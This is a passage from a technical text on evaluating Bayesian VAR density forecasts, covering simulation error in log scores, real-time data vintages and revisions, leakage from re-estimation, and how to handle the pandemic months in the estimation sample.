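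They then timed three estimators of the total score from 1970:Q1 to 2019:Q4, using the BVAR with Student t shocks. They ran each estimator 50 times, with 2,000 draws and a different seed each time.

| Estimator | Mean total score | Standard deviation across seeds | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged density | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Difference, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
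| Difference, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

Chib's method was about 11 times as fast as the averaged density and had a quarter of its standard deviation. The averaged density would need about 15 times as many draws to match that precision. Bridge sampling was slow here because it used posterior draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower algorithm. The bridge step took a tiny part of the time.

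The table also supports the bias formula. The averaged density's total has a standard deviation of 0.54, so the formula gives a downward bias of 0.54²/2, or about 0.15. The mean of that total is 0.12 to 0.14 below the other two means.

### What the alternative costs

For a single ordinary quarter, the difference estimator is worse than the averaged density. It subtracts two marginal likelihoods with independent simulation errors, so their variances add, whereas the averaged density has only one small error when the outcome is near the centre. Gustafsson and Villani saw this in the Student t model, where the individual quarters around 1980 were no longer outliers. Over a long evaluation period, the difference estimator is better because the averaged density adds a new error every quarter, while the difference has only two errors however many quarters lie between the end points.

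An economist can therefore average densities in ordinary quarters and use the difference estimator for the few outliers. Gustafsson and Villani tested a similar combination when choosing between two priors for a regression on 35 Scottish hill races, some of them known outliers. When they re-estimated the most difficult observations with the averaged density, the preferred prior could change with the random seed. When they used the difference estimator instead, the two priors' scores were clearly separate.

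A difference of two totals also gives only the final cumulative score, so tracking the score quarter by quarter requires a marginal likelihood at every date. The identity does not give a score for inflation alone or for a forecast a year ahead, and it fails when the data are revised between forecast dates.

The method depends above all on an accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is difficult to get in large models. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* reports 100 repeated estimates for a 15-variable model, each from 50,000 posterior draws. Even an improved version of one standard estimator sometimes gave values far too low and seemed to underestimate the marginal likelihood overall. Integrating out parameters also improves these estimates. *The marginal likelihood of dynamic mixture models* reports that removing scale parameters analytically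 made four estimators more accurate, including Chib's method and bridge sampling.

Sequential Monte Carlo can compute both the month-by-month scores and their total. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (Chopin, Fulop and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for BVARs with stochastic volatility and applies it to six monthly US series. The algorithm starts with 7,500 parameter draws from the posterior of a 236-month training sample. For each new month, it computes the predictive density of the observed data as a weighted average of the densities under each draw, then gives more weight to the draws that predicted the data well. The product of the monthly predictive densities is the marginal likelihood of the data after the training sample. When a few draws have most of the weight, the algorithm replaces the set with new draws.

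Each monthly density is still an average over draws, so a few draws can dominate it when the outcome is extreme. The algorithm processes one variable at a time and can refresh the draws between variables, which should reduce this problem. But each refresh reprocesses all the data so far, so it takes more computation as the sample grows.

### Checking the simulation error

An economist can find out fairly cheaply whether a score difference is larger than its simulation error.

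1. Test the code on a model with a known answer. Run the simulation estimator on the conjugate BVAR and compare the result with the exact Student t score, including in the most extreme quarter.
2. Average conditional densities instead of smoothing simulated outcomes, integrate out whatever has a formula, and keep all the draws.
3. In each quarter, look at the share of the total height that comes from the largest few draws. A large share marks a quarter with an unreliable score, and the economist can re-estimate that quarter with the difference of two marginal likelihoods.
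4. Repeat the whole exercise with at least five seeds, for the benchmark as well as the rival, and including any search for the best tightness.
5. Report the standard deviation of the score difference across seeds next to the difference itself. This measures only the simulation error, and a difference that is stable across seeds may still be due to the particular quarters in the sample.
6. Estimate the bias of each model's total as minus half its variance across seeds. To reduce it, average the heights from all the runs for each quarter before taking the log. Averaging the logs from different runs reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

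If two models each have a total score with a standard deviation of 0.54 across seeds, as in the Student t example, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.76. With a true lead of 1 log unit, the estimated difference would then have the wrong sign in about one comparison in ten. Four times as many draws would halve the standard deviation and reduce this to fewer than one comparison in 200.

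## Data vintages and the choice of outcome

Even an exactly computed score depends on which version of the data the economist uses. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that statistical offices publish early estimates from incomplete sources because users want figures quickly. The offices revise these estimates as more information arrives. In a real-time comparison, the revisions change both the data used to estimate each model and the outcome used to score its density forecast.

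The made-up figures below show growth in three quarters as four vintages would report it.

| Quarter | Q2 vintage | Q3 vintage | Q4 vintage | Latest vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Q2 | | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Q3 | | | 2.4 | 1.9 |

As in Clark's exercise, the data in each vintage end one quarter before the vintage date, so a one-step forecast from the Q2 vintage is a forecast of Q2, which economists often call a nowcast. A four-step forecast from the same vintage is for Q1 of the next year, only three quarters after the vintage date.

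Let $y_t^{v}$ be the value for quarter $t$ in vintage $v$. The first release is $y_t^{t+1}$, and the eighth estimate, about two years later, is $y_t^{t+8}$.

### Archives of old data

A real-time exercise requires archived data vintages. For the United States, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. The bank updates it every month and also offers files of the first, second and third releases of selected variables. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set*, the archive went online in June 1999 and its vintages go back to November 1965.

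The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs two more vintage databases. ALFRED stores past versions of individual series, so an economist can reconstruct the data available on a given day. Ankargren and colleagues did this for the tenth day of each month. FRED-MD is a ready-made monthly panel of more than a hundred series, with vintages starting in August 1999.

The Euro Area Real Time Database comes from the European Central Bank's *Monthly Bulletin*, which recorded the latest figures for the bank's Governing Council. Its first vintage dates from January 2001, and many of its series start only in 1999. Euro-area exercises therefore begin with very short estimation samples, so Pfarrhofer used no vintage from before 2004.

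Archives often store levels, and growth rates computed from them can be wrong if they mix vintages. Suppose that real GDP for Q1 is 100 in the Q2 vintage. The statistical office then changes the base year, and the Q3 vintage shows 110 for Q1 and 112.2 for Q2. Growth in Q2 is 2 per cent, but an economist who compares the first releases of Q1 and Q2 gets 12.2 per cent. Computing each growth rate within a single vintage avoids this error. The forecasting package documented in macroforecast's *Real-Time Vintages* warns users when its growth calculation could mix vintages.

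### Filling the gaps at the end of a vintage

The latest rows of a vintage are usually incomplete, a pattern economists call a ragged edge. In the data of Ankargren and colleagues, by the tenth of a typical month, the previous month's employment, unemployment and interest rates were available, but consumption, inflation and industrial production were not. Occasionally a figure is never published. The US consumer price index for October 2025 is unavailable, so *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) uses the September and November values to forecast December.

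The simplest response is to cut the sample at the last complete month, but this discards the most recent information. A VAR with normal shocks offers a better one, because its shocks are correlated across variables and the published figures are therefore informative about the missing ones. Pfarrhofer sets out the method. Order the variables so that the missing ones come first, and split the model's forecast for the month into $\mu_1$ for the missing variables and $\mu_2$ for the published ones, whose actual values are $y_2$. Split the covariance matrix of the month's forecast errors, given the parameters and earlier data, in the same way. The missing values are then normal with mean and variance

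$$\bar\mu=\mu_1+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(y_2-\mu_2),\qquad \bar\Sigma=\Sigma_{11}-\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

Suppose the model forecasts inflation of 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, and no change in the oil price with a standard deviation of 10. The two forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 5. The oil price turns out to have risen by 20 per cent. The mean for the missing inflation figure becomes 2 + (5/100) × 20 = 3 per cent, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. The variance would fall by the same amount whatever the oil price did.

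$\Sigma$ has to be the full covariance matrix. If it were diagonal, as in Litterman's version of the BVAR, the published figures would not change the forecast of the missing ones.

In each pass of the Gibbs sampler, the economist draws the missing values from this distribution, then draws the coefficients as if the data were complete. The forecast density therefore includes the uncertainty about the missing values. If next month's inflation depends on this month's with a coefficient of 0.5, the missing value in the example adds 0.5² × 0.75, or about 0.19, to the variance of next month's forecast.

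A model that fills gaps in the latest data has an advantage over a benchmark that does not. Ankargren and colleagues compared models that combine monthly and quarterly data, and handle ragged edges automatically, with benchmark BVARs estimated only on complete rows. The mixed models forecast GDP growth more accurately for the current quarter and the next, but the quarterly benchmark was generally more accurate at longer horizons, as one would expect if much of the early lead came from fresher data. Filling the benchmark's gaps in the same way would show how much of the lead comes from the model itself.

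### Which published value counts as the outcome

Suppose a rival model's density for Q2 growth is N(2, 1) and the benchmark's is N(1.2, 1). The Q2 row of the first table gives three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value | Rival's score | Benchmark's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2.2 | −0.94 | −1.42 | +0.48 |
| Second release | 2.9 | −1.32 | −2.36 | +1.04 |
| Latest vintage | 0.8 | −1.64 | −1.00 | −0.64 |

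The rival scores higher than the benchmark on both early releases and lower on the final figure, although neither density has changed. When two normal densities have the same variance, the difference in their log scores is linear in the outcome. Here it is 0.8 × (outcome − 1.6), so the revision from 2.9 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.8 × 2.1, or 1.68. The slope is the distance between the two central forecasts divided by the common variance, so a revision of a given size changes the score difference most in quarters when the central forecasts are far apart.

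Much of the effect of data revisions on the score difference averages out over many quarters. If the two predictive densities have equal variances, revisions change the average difference only if they tend to move the data towards one model's forecasts and away from the other's. If the variances differ, even purely random revisions matter, because they add variation to the outcome, which favours the wider density.

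Economists have not settled on one convention, and each has an argument behind it.

The first release suits a forecaster who wants to predict the number that will appear on publication day. It is also the earliest outcome available, and later changes in definition do not affect it.

Clark and others prefer to score forecasts against the second available figure. Ankargren and colleagues reason that this figure is less noisy than the first, but that statisticians still produce it under roughly the definitions and methods the forecaster knew. No model could have foreseen a change of definition ten years later, so it seems unfair to score a model on data that reflect such a change.

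Figures two or three years old, such as the Bank of England's, already include most of the routine revisions. Economists who choose them are looking for the point after which further revisions are small and unpredictable, but that point is not always easy to find. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) report that the revisions that make estimates of US productivity trends less reliable typically come several years after the first release. Waiting for later figures also shortens the test period. If a study has data up to the end of 2019 and scores year-ahead forecasts on the eighth estimate, the last forecasts it can score are from early 2017.

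The latest vintage gives the best available estimate of what happened, but some of its outcomes have had more time to be revised than others. When Ankargren and colleagues scored forecasts made from 2005 onwards on data running to the end of 2018, the earliest outcomes had been open to revision for more than a decade and the last ones for hardly any time. Repeating the exercise with a newer vintage will also give different scores.

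Ankargren and colleagues ran their evaluation with both the latest vintage and the second available one. Only a few rankings changed. The gains in GDP forecasts from mixing monthly and quarterly data were larger with the second available vintage.

The choice of which estimate to treat as the outcome also determines when a score can be computed. Anyone weighting models by their past scores in real time can use only outcomes that have already been published. McAdam and Warne (2024), in *Density forecast combinations*, distinguish the information lag, between a vintage and the outcomes used to compute the weights, from the observation lag, between a vintage and the outcomes used to judge the forecasts. If forecasts are scored only against the eighth estimate, the scores for the latest two years are always missing.

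### News, noise and the width of a density

The right width for a density also depends on which release it forecasts and on why statisticians revise the data. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) drew the standard distinction between news and noise. A revision is news if it reflects information that nobody had when the early figure came out. The early figure was then an efficient estimate, so the revision can't be predicted from it, and mature figures are more variable than early ones. A revision is noise if it removes measurement error from the early figure, which makes mature figures less variable. In that case, high first releases tend to be revised down and low ones up.

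Clements and Galvão (2022), in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, use a small model to show what follows for forecasts. The final value of growth, $y_t$, arrives one quarter after the first release:

$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\eta_t+v_t,\qquad y_t^{t+1}=y_t-v_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

The first release already includes the shock $\eta_t$, along with measurement error $\varepsilon_t$. The news $v_t$ enters only with the revision. Revisions are pure news when $\varepsilon_t$ is always zero and pure noise when $v_t$ is always zero.

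In real-time forecasting, economists usually estimate the model on the latest vintage available at the forecast origin. Nearly all the figures in that vintage have been revised, so the estimates describe how final values behave. But the forecast starts from the last figure in the vintage, which is a first release. The resulting density therefore has the variance of $\eta_t+v_t$, whichever release the economist means to predict.

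If revisions are pure news, the final value for the latest quarter is its first release plus a revision $v_T$ that is still unknown. Next quarter's first release therefore equals $\phi$ times the current first release, plus $\phi v_T$, plus $\eta_{T+1}$, and its forecast variance is $\sigma_\eta^2+\phi^2\sigma_v^2$. The final value for that quarter also includes $v_{T+1}$, which adds $\sigma_v^2$ to the variance. A density for a later release should therefore include the variance of the revision.

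The next table sets $\phi$ to 0.5, the variance of $\eta$ to 1 and the variance of the revision to 0.5.

| Revisions | Variance from the usual method | Right variance, first release | Right variance, final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1.50 | 1.125 | 1.625 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.09 |

For a first release, the usual density is too wide when revisions are news and too narrow when they are noise. Using the right density instead raises the expected log score by 0.019 with news and by 0.080 with noise, where the usual density is overconfident. (With noise, the right central forecast also gives less weight to the latest figure, since part of it is error.)

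A density that is right for one release can also score worse than a rival on another. For example, if the first release of growth follows N(2, 1), the earlier density N(2, 1) keeps its expected lead of 0.32 over N(2, 4). If news then adds a revision with a variance of 1, the final value follows N(2, 2), and N(2, 1) trails N(2, 4) by an expected 0.06.

Actual data revisions are seldom purely of one type. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) cites work by Aruoba showing that they depart from economists' common assumptions.

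### Two ways to allow for revisions

Clements and Galvão tested two alternatives to the usual method. One changes only the data that go into the estimation. Economists call it estimation on real-time vintages, and it pairs the first release of each quarter with the lags as they stood one vintage earlier:

$$y_t^{t+1}=c+A_1\,y_{t-1}^{t}+\dots+A_p\,y_{t-p}^{t}+e_t .$$

In the first table of this section, an economist with one lag and the Q4 vintage would normally regress 2.9 on 1.8 and 2.4 on 2.9. With real-time vintages, the regressions are 2.2 on 1.5 and 2.4 on 2.2, so the regressor is always a first release, like the one used in the forecast. In the small model above, this gives the right density for the first release in large samples with either kind of revision, but not necessarily for later releases. With the news figures above, its density for the final value has a variance of 1.125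 instead of the correct 1.625, and its log score is 0.04 lower than the usual method's.

The other alternative is to model the revisions explicitly, following a 2012 method by Kundan Kishor and Evan Koenig. The model has a VAR for the "true" values, which Clements and Galvão take to be the eighth estimates, and equations for the gaps between earlier estimates and the true values. The shocks in the two parts can be correlated, so revisions can contain news. For the last two years, when the true values are still unknown, the Kalman filter estimates them from the releases so far. The model then gives a separate density for each release of the same quarter. The 2022 paper's contribution was to estimate this model by Gibbs sampling, with several rounds of revision and stochastic volatility in both parts.

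Clements and Galvão used four quarterly variables: real GDP growth, GDP deflator inflation, unemployment and a three-month interest rate. Interest rates are not revised and unemployment is revised only slightly, so the revision equations cover only growth and inflation. The forecast origins were the 68 quarters from 2000:Q2 to 2017:Q1 for the United States and the 50 quarters from 2004:Q4 for the United Kingdom, and the estimation sample grew at each origin. They computed the log score with the formula for a normal density.

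The table shows each method's average gain over the usual method for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from BVARs with stochastic volatility. The signs are the reverse of the paper's, so positive numbers are improvements.

| Series | Outcome | Real-time vintages | Revision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | First release | −0.008 | +0.096 |
| US growth | Eighth estimate | −0.158 | +0.030 |
| US inflation | First release | +0.049 | +0.112 |
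| US inflation | Eighth estimate | +0.012 | +0.123 |
| UK growth | First release | +0.012 | +0.080 |
| UK growth | Eighth estimate | −0.100 | +0.143 |
| UK inflation | First release | +0.086 | +0.068 |
| UK inflation | Eighth estimate | −0.005 | −0.072 |

The revision model improved seven of the eight scores, but only three of the gains were significant at the 10 per cent level. These were for US growth on the first release and US inflation on both outcomes. None of the gains from using real-time vintages was significant at that level. The choice of outcome can decide a comparison, as it did for UK inflation, where both methods beat the usual one on the first release but lost to it on the eighth estimate.

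Real-time vintages did poorly on the eighth estimate of US growth, which fits the theory. The revision model's growth densities were narrower for the first release than for the eighth estimate, as they should be if revisions are news. A method aimed at the first release should then be too confident about later estimates.

The revision model did less well for US inflation a year ahead, losing 0.070 on the first release and 0.056 on the eighth estimate. For UK growth a year ahead, it gained 1.57 and 1.94 per quarter. These gains are very large for a log score but were only just significant, so a few quarters probably produced most of them.

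Real-time vintages were more useful in BVARs with constant variances, where they raised the score for the first release of US growth by 0.098. But switching to stochastic volatility while keeping the usual method raised the same score by 0.216, from −0.997 to −0.781, about twice as much as any treatment of the revisions did.

Clements and Galvão used simulated data to investigate why stochastic volatility might make real-time vintages redundant. The data came from a revision model whose shocks had constant variances. In a typical vintage, the last few observations have not yet been fully revised and have a different variance from the earlier ones, so a model with changing variances can pick up a difference that comes from the age of the data. The simulations gave this idea some support. One quarter ahead, stochastic volatility mostly harmed the forecasts, as expected when the true variances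 are constant. Four quarters ahead, it improved the score for the first release of growth in 60 per cent of the 288 simulated data sets, although its average score was lower. Using real-time vintages in a constant-variance BVAR improved the one-quarter score for the first release in 86 per cent of the data sets.

### Why real-time scores no longer sum to a marginal likelihood

On a fixed data set, the one-step log scores sum to the log marginal likelihood, because each outcome joins the data used for the next forecast. Data revisions break this equality. For example, an economist might score the Q2 forecast against a Q2 figure of 2.2, but by the time of the Q4 forecast that figure has been revised to 2.9, and the Q1 figure has changed too.

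To see what is left of the identity, let $Y^{v}$ be the whole of vintage $v$, which ends in quarter $v-1$, and let $m(\cdot)$ be a model's marginal likelihood for a data set. Bayes' rule still holds at a single origin. If $y_t^{*}$ is the value that the economist has chosen as the outcome, then

$$\ln p(y_t^{*}\mid Y^{t})=\ln m(Y^{t},y_t^{*})-\ln m(Y^{t}).$$

The term $m(Y^t,y_t^*)$ refers to a spliced data set: the old vintage with the outcome added at the end. Summing over the origins from $t_0+1$ to $T$ and rearranging gives

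$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\ln p(y_t^{*}\mid Y^{t})=\ln m(Y^{T+1})-\ln m(Y^{t_0+1})+\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\big[\ln m(Y^{t},y_t^{*})-\ln m(Y^{t+1})\big].$$

If the data are not revised, the spliced data set is identical to the next vintage, every bracketed term is zero, and the earlier identity holds. Revisions leave bracketed terms that differ between models, so these terms do not cancel when the economist subtracts the benchmark's total.

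A two-quarter example shows how far the real-time lead in log predictive score can be from the log Bayes factor when data are revised. Under the benchmark, growth is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The rival has the same variance but an unknown mean with a N(0, 1) prior. First-quarter growth is initially reported as 2, which gives the rival a lead of 0.65. The statistical office then revises that figure to 1. The rival updates on the revised figure and gains another 0.21 when second-quarter growth is also reported as 1. Its real-time lead is 0.87, whereas the log Bayes factor is 0.12 on the latest vintage, where growth is 1 in both quarters, and 0.95 on the unrevised figures of 2 and 1.

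The log score is still proper at each forecast origin, and the real-time total is a fair record of how well the densities did. But a lead of 3 in that total can't be read as posterior odds of 20 to 1.

The failure also increases the computation needed for the marginal-likelihood difference, the estimator that needed only two marginal likelihoods for a whole evaluation period. In real time the economist has to compute the difference at every origin, using one marginal likelihood for the vintage and another for the vintage with the outcome added. The 68 US origins above therefore require 136 estimates per model. Each pair adds its own simulation error, so the estimator no longer contains only two errors in total. This hardly matters for the conjugate BVAR, because its marginal likelihood has a formula. For other models, the extra computation is one more reason to reserve the difference estimator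 for extreme quarters.

If a model assigned a density to everything published in each new vintage, including revised figures, the chain rule would apply again, and the log scores for whole vintages would add up to the log marginal likelihood of all the vintages together. A standard BVAR assigns no density to revisions, so it could not serve as the benchmark for such a score.

### Whether real-time data change the ranking

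Real-time data are laborious to assemble. Truncating one revised data set is easier and keeps the chain rule intact, but *Forecasting* warns that it may exaggerate how well a model would have done. This need not affect a comparison if every model benefits equally. Pfarrhofer tested whether the two designs rank models the same way.

The twelve models were VARs with two lags and stochastic volatility, estimated on monthly data. They had 3, 6 or 11 variables and constant or drifting coefficients, and some also included five principal components, which are weighted averages that summarise a large panel of other series. In the real-time design, each model was estimated at every origin on that month's vintage, with the gaps filled as described above. The pseudo out-of-sample design used the January 2019 vintage, cut off at the same dates. The score was the cumulative joint log score for inflation,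 unemployment and a short-term interest rate.

Each month Pfarrhofer ranked the models in both designs and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. This is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs are in opposite order and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

For the United States the correlation was close to 1 for much of the sample, especially after 2010. The main exception was one quarter ahead, where it fell to about zero during and just after the Great Recession. Even when the two rankings agreed on the joint score, they could disagree on single variables. In one-month-ahead densities for unemployment, they were unrelated until the Great Recession, and their correlation was only about 0.3 at the end of the sample.

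In the euro area, the designs often gave conflicting rankings at short horizons. One month ahead, their correlation was around zero during and between the two recessions in the sample, and negative in some periods. One quarter ahead, the rankings agreed early on, but the correlation turned negative after the European debt crisis. One year ahead, the rankings agreed throughout, except for a brief spell early in the sample.

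In one-month-ahead forecasts for the euro area, the small model with constant coefficients and no principal components ranked first on truncated revised data but second to last on real-time data. The model that led for most of the real-time sample had eleven variables, drifting coefficients and principal components. An economist who relied on truncated revised data would have recommended one of the worst models for actual use.

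Scores were also lower with real-time data than with revised data at the one-month and one-quarter horizons, for every model in the United States and most in the euro area, and the densities were wider. In the Great Recession, a small euro-area model kept underpredicting unemployment with real-time data but tracked it more closely with revised data. A year ahead, some models did better with real-time data.

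Both designs used the final vintage as the outcome. Pfarrhofer's results therefore concern the models' input data and leave open how the rankings would change if forecasts were scored against first releases. The real-time models had the harder task of predicting final values from early figures, whereas in the pseudo out-of-sample design the inputs and the outcome came from the same vintage. The comparison also combines the effects of revisions and missing data, and the euro area has more gaps, so we cannot tell from the rankings alone which caused the reversals.

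In the 2024 published version, Pfarrhofer also varied the treatment of the shock variances. The gap between the designs was again larger for the euro area, and stochastic volatility was particularly useful for accurate real-time forecasts.

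## Re-estimating the models at each forecast date

Using the right vintage keeps later data out of the estimation sample. But later information can still enter a test, which economists call leakage, if the economist computes something once on all the data and then uses it at every forecast origin.

### What to recompute at each origin

An honest test recomputes the following at every origin, for the benchmark as well as its rivals.

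- Coefficients. Least squares on the full sample fits the coefficients to the very outcomes that the economist then scores. In the earlier example with 43 coefficients, the mean squared error inside the sample was less than half of that on a new quarter.
- Shock variances. Suppose the standard deviation of the shocks falls from 4 to 2, and an economist who knows this builds the date of the fall into the model. The model's density then has the right width from the first calm quarter. A forecaster at the time would still have used 4, at an expected cost of 0.32 log units.
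- Prior scales. The Minnesota prior divides by $\sigma_j$, the residual standard deviation of variable $j$. If the pandemic triples the full-sample $\sigma_j$, the prior on that variable's lags in other equations becomes three times as tight, even for forecasts made in the 1990s.
- Tightness. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, found that three pandemic months, treated as ordinary data, made the best-fitting Minnesota prior much looser. An economist who chose the tightness once on such a sample would apply the looser prior to every earlier forecast.
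- Standardisation. Economists often subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation before estimation. If growth averaged 3 per cent in the first half of the sample and 2 per cent in the second, the full-sample mean is 2.5. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero then pulls the early forecasts towards 2.5, halfway to a slowdown that has not yet happened.
- Choice of variables. Suppose none of 20 candidate variables is useful, and each one's gain in total score is an independent draw with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 log units. The best of the 20 will appear to gain 5.6 on average.

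Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness when the data are a time series, because it predicts each observation from all the others, including later ones. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that this makes estimates of forecast accuracy too optimistic, and recommend predicting each observation only from earlier ones.

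### Growing samples and moving windows

Under recursive estimation, the sample starts at a fixed date and grows by one quarter at each forecast origin. Under rolling estimation, the sample drops its oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one, so its length stays fixed. Some studies use a fixed scheme, which estimates the model only once, at the first origin. This scheme uses no data from after the forecast date, but it repeats the same estimation errors in every forecast.

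Clark and McCracken set out Kenneth West's theory of how estimation error adds to the variance of the average score difference. The size of its direct contribution depends on the estimation scheme. When the test period is as long as the first estimation sample, the multiplier is 0.61 for recursive estimation, 0.67 for rolling and 1 for fixed. When the test period is twice as long as that sample, the multipliers are 0.90, 0.83 and 2.

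These figures assume that the true parameters never change. If they do change, old data make the estimates worse. Suppose the standard deviation of the shocks is 4 for 100 quarters and then falls to 2, and an economist forecasts 40 quarters after the fall with a constant-variance model. Recursive estimation gives an average variance of

$$s^2=\frac{100\times16+40\times4}{140}=12.57,$$

although the true variance is now 4. If the central forecast is right, the expected loss from issuing a normal density with variance $s^2$ is

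$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac{4}{s^2}-1\right]=0.23 .$$

An 80-quarter window contains 40 turbulent and 40 calm quarters, so its average variance is 10 and the loss is 0.16. A 40-quarter window contains only calm quarters and avoids this loss, but it leaves little data for estimating the coefficients. The last column of the table shows the expected loss from estimating nine coefficients by least squares, assuming for simplicity that the shock variance never changed.

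| Estimation sample | Average variance | Loss from outdated variance | Loss from noisy coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 140 quarters | 12.57 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Last 80 quarters | 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Last 40 quarters | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |

With an 80-quarter window, the length Clark used, the loss caused by the fall in variance disappears once 80 quarters have passed. After 100 quarters, recursive estimation still loses 0.16 in log score per quarter. If the variance had not fallen, the longest sample would have been best. The economist doesn't know in advance which case applies, and picking the window with the best scores afterwards is another way of using information that wasn't available at the forecast date.

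A tighter prior reduces the loss from estimating noisy coefficients on a short window. Stochastic volatility helps more because it lets the variance change while still using all the data to estimate the coefficients. It also gives turbulent quarters less weight. If the model estimates the variances well, a quarter with a standard deviation of 4 gets one-fourth the weight of a quarter with a standard deviation of 2, so the 140 quarters hold as much information about the coefficients as 65 calm ones.

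### The cost of repeated simulation

A model without a closed-form posterior needs a new simulation at every forecast origin. Twelve models and 180 monthly origins require 2,160 simulations. At ten minutes each, they take 15 days on one processor, or 75 days with five random seeds. Simulations for different origins don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time on many processors. The conjugate BVAR avoids most of this computation.

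The economist can save time by reusing the previous origin's posterior draws. If the history stays the same, the economist can weight each draw by the density it gave to the new observation, as in the sequential Monte Carlo method of Chopin and colleagues. This is called importance reweighting. With weights that sum to one, the effective number of draws is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier growth example with three draws, it is 2.9 if growth is 3 per cent, but only 1.8 if growth is −6 per cent.

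The economist can therefore tell from the weights when reuse is failing. Bürkner and colleagues smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them, which also gives a diagnostic of how good the approximation is. The economist then needs a new simulation only where the diagnostic is poor, which greatly reduces the computation.

Revisions to past data make reuse much harder. The weight on a draw becomes the ratio of two whole-sample likelihoods,

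$$w(\theta)=\frac{p(Y^{t+1}\mid\theta)}{p(Y^{t}\mid\theta)},$$

where $Y^t$ is the old vintage and $Y^{t+1}$ the new one. A revision to the whole history can move the posterior much further than one new quarter does. Suppose growth has an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 2, and the economist has 140 quarters of data. A new quarter one standard deviation from the mean leaves more than 99 per cent of the effective number of draws. A change of definition that raises every past growth rate by 0.2 points moves the posterior mean by 1.2 posterior standard deviations, and leaves about 25 per cent. If ten independent series had revisions like this, less than one draw in a million would remain, so a set of 10,000 draws would be useless.

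Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2021), in *Online estimation of DSGE models*, deal with this by moving from the old posterior to the new one in small steps. (DSGE models derive the behaviour of the economy from the decisions of households, firms and the central bank.) Their method uses the likelihood

$$p(Y^{t+1}\mid\theta)^{\varphi}\;p(Y^{t}\mid\theta)^{1-\varphi}$$

and raises $\varphi$ from 0 to 1. At each step it increases $\varphi$ only until the effective number of draws has fallen by a set share, such as 2 per cent. It then reweights the draws, replaces them with a new set if the weights have become too uneven, and moves each one with a short run of MCMC. Large revisions simply need more steps.

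Cai and colleagues tested the method by adding 38 quarters, from 2007:Q2 to 2016:Q3, to a US sample that began in 1966. Updating the earlier estimates of a small model took 0.98 minutes, compared with 3.13 minutes for estimating it from scratch. For a model with seven data series, updating took 85 minutes instead of 140. The two approaches were about equally precise. The test added the financial crisis all at once, which makes the earlier estimates hard to reuse, but it did not include data revisions.

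An economist can also start from a simpler model. Mlikota and Schorfheide (2022), in *Sequential Monte Carlo With Model Tempering*, turn posterior draws from a model with a fast likelihood into draws from the model of interest, and cut running times by 27 to 88 per cent. One of their applications is a VAR with stochastic volatility. In a real-time exercise, the economist can estimate both models on the same vintage, so revisions between vintages don't matter.

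### Pandemic months in the estimation sample

In April 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. A BVAR with constant variances can fit such a month only by changing its coefficients. When Lenza and Primiceri estimated a monthly US model on data from December 1988 to May 2020 and treated March to May 2020 as ordinary months, the responses to shocks were explosive.

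Their remedy is to multiply all the shocks in month $t$ by a common factor $s_t$, which is 1 before March 2020. Dividing the data for each month by $s_t$ gives back an ordinary BVAR, so the closed-form results still apply, and they can use the marginal likelihood to choose the factors together with the prior tightness. The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. An observation's weight is proportional to $1/s_t^2$, so April 2020 counted about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month.

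With so little weight on these months, the coefficients were close to those from a sample that ended in February 2020. Lenza and Primiceri therefore accepted dropping the months for estimating coefficients but not for forecasting, because the resulting densities ignored the greater size of the shocks. They wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

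Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend dropping the observations for March to June 2020 and keeping the later months. They published monthly forecasts from April 2020 to August 2021, using an eleven-variable BVAR with an estimation sample that stopped in January 2020. The forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but from July onwards they were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They also tried rescaling, which gave similar point forecasts but unreasonably wide intervals, because the estimated scaling factor fell too slowly.

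The disagreement is mostly about how quickly volatility returned to normal. After May 2020, Lenza and Primiceri let the excess of $s_t$ over 1 shrink by a constant proportion each month. Their sample ended in May, so the rate came entirely from their prior, centred on 20 per cent. At that rate, an $s_t$ of 20 would still be 2.3 a year later. If the shocks were back to normal by then, a density 2.3 times too wide would lose 0.43 log units per variable each month. If they were still 2.3 times their normal size, a density of normal width would lose 1.32. The log score therefore gives some reason to prefer the wider density when the decay is uncertain.

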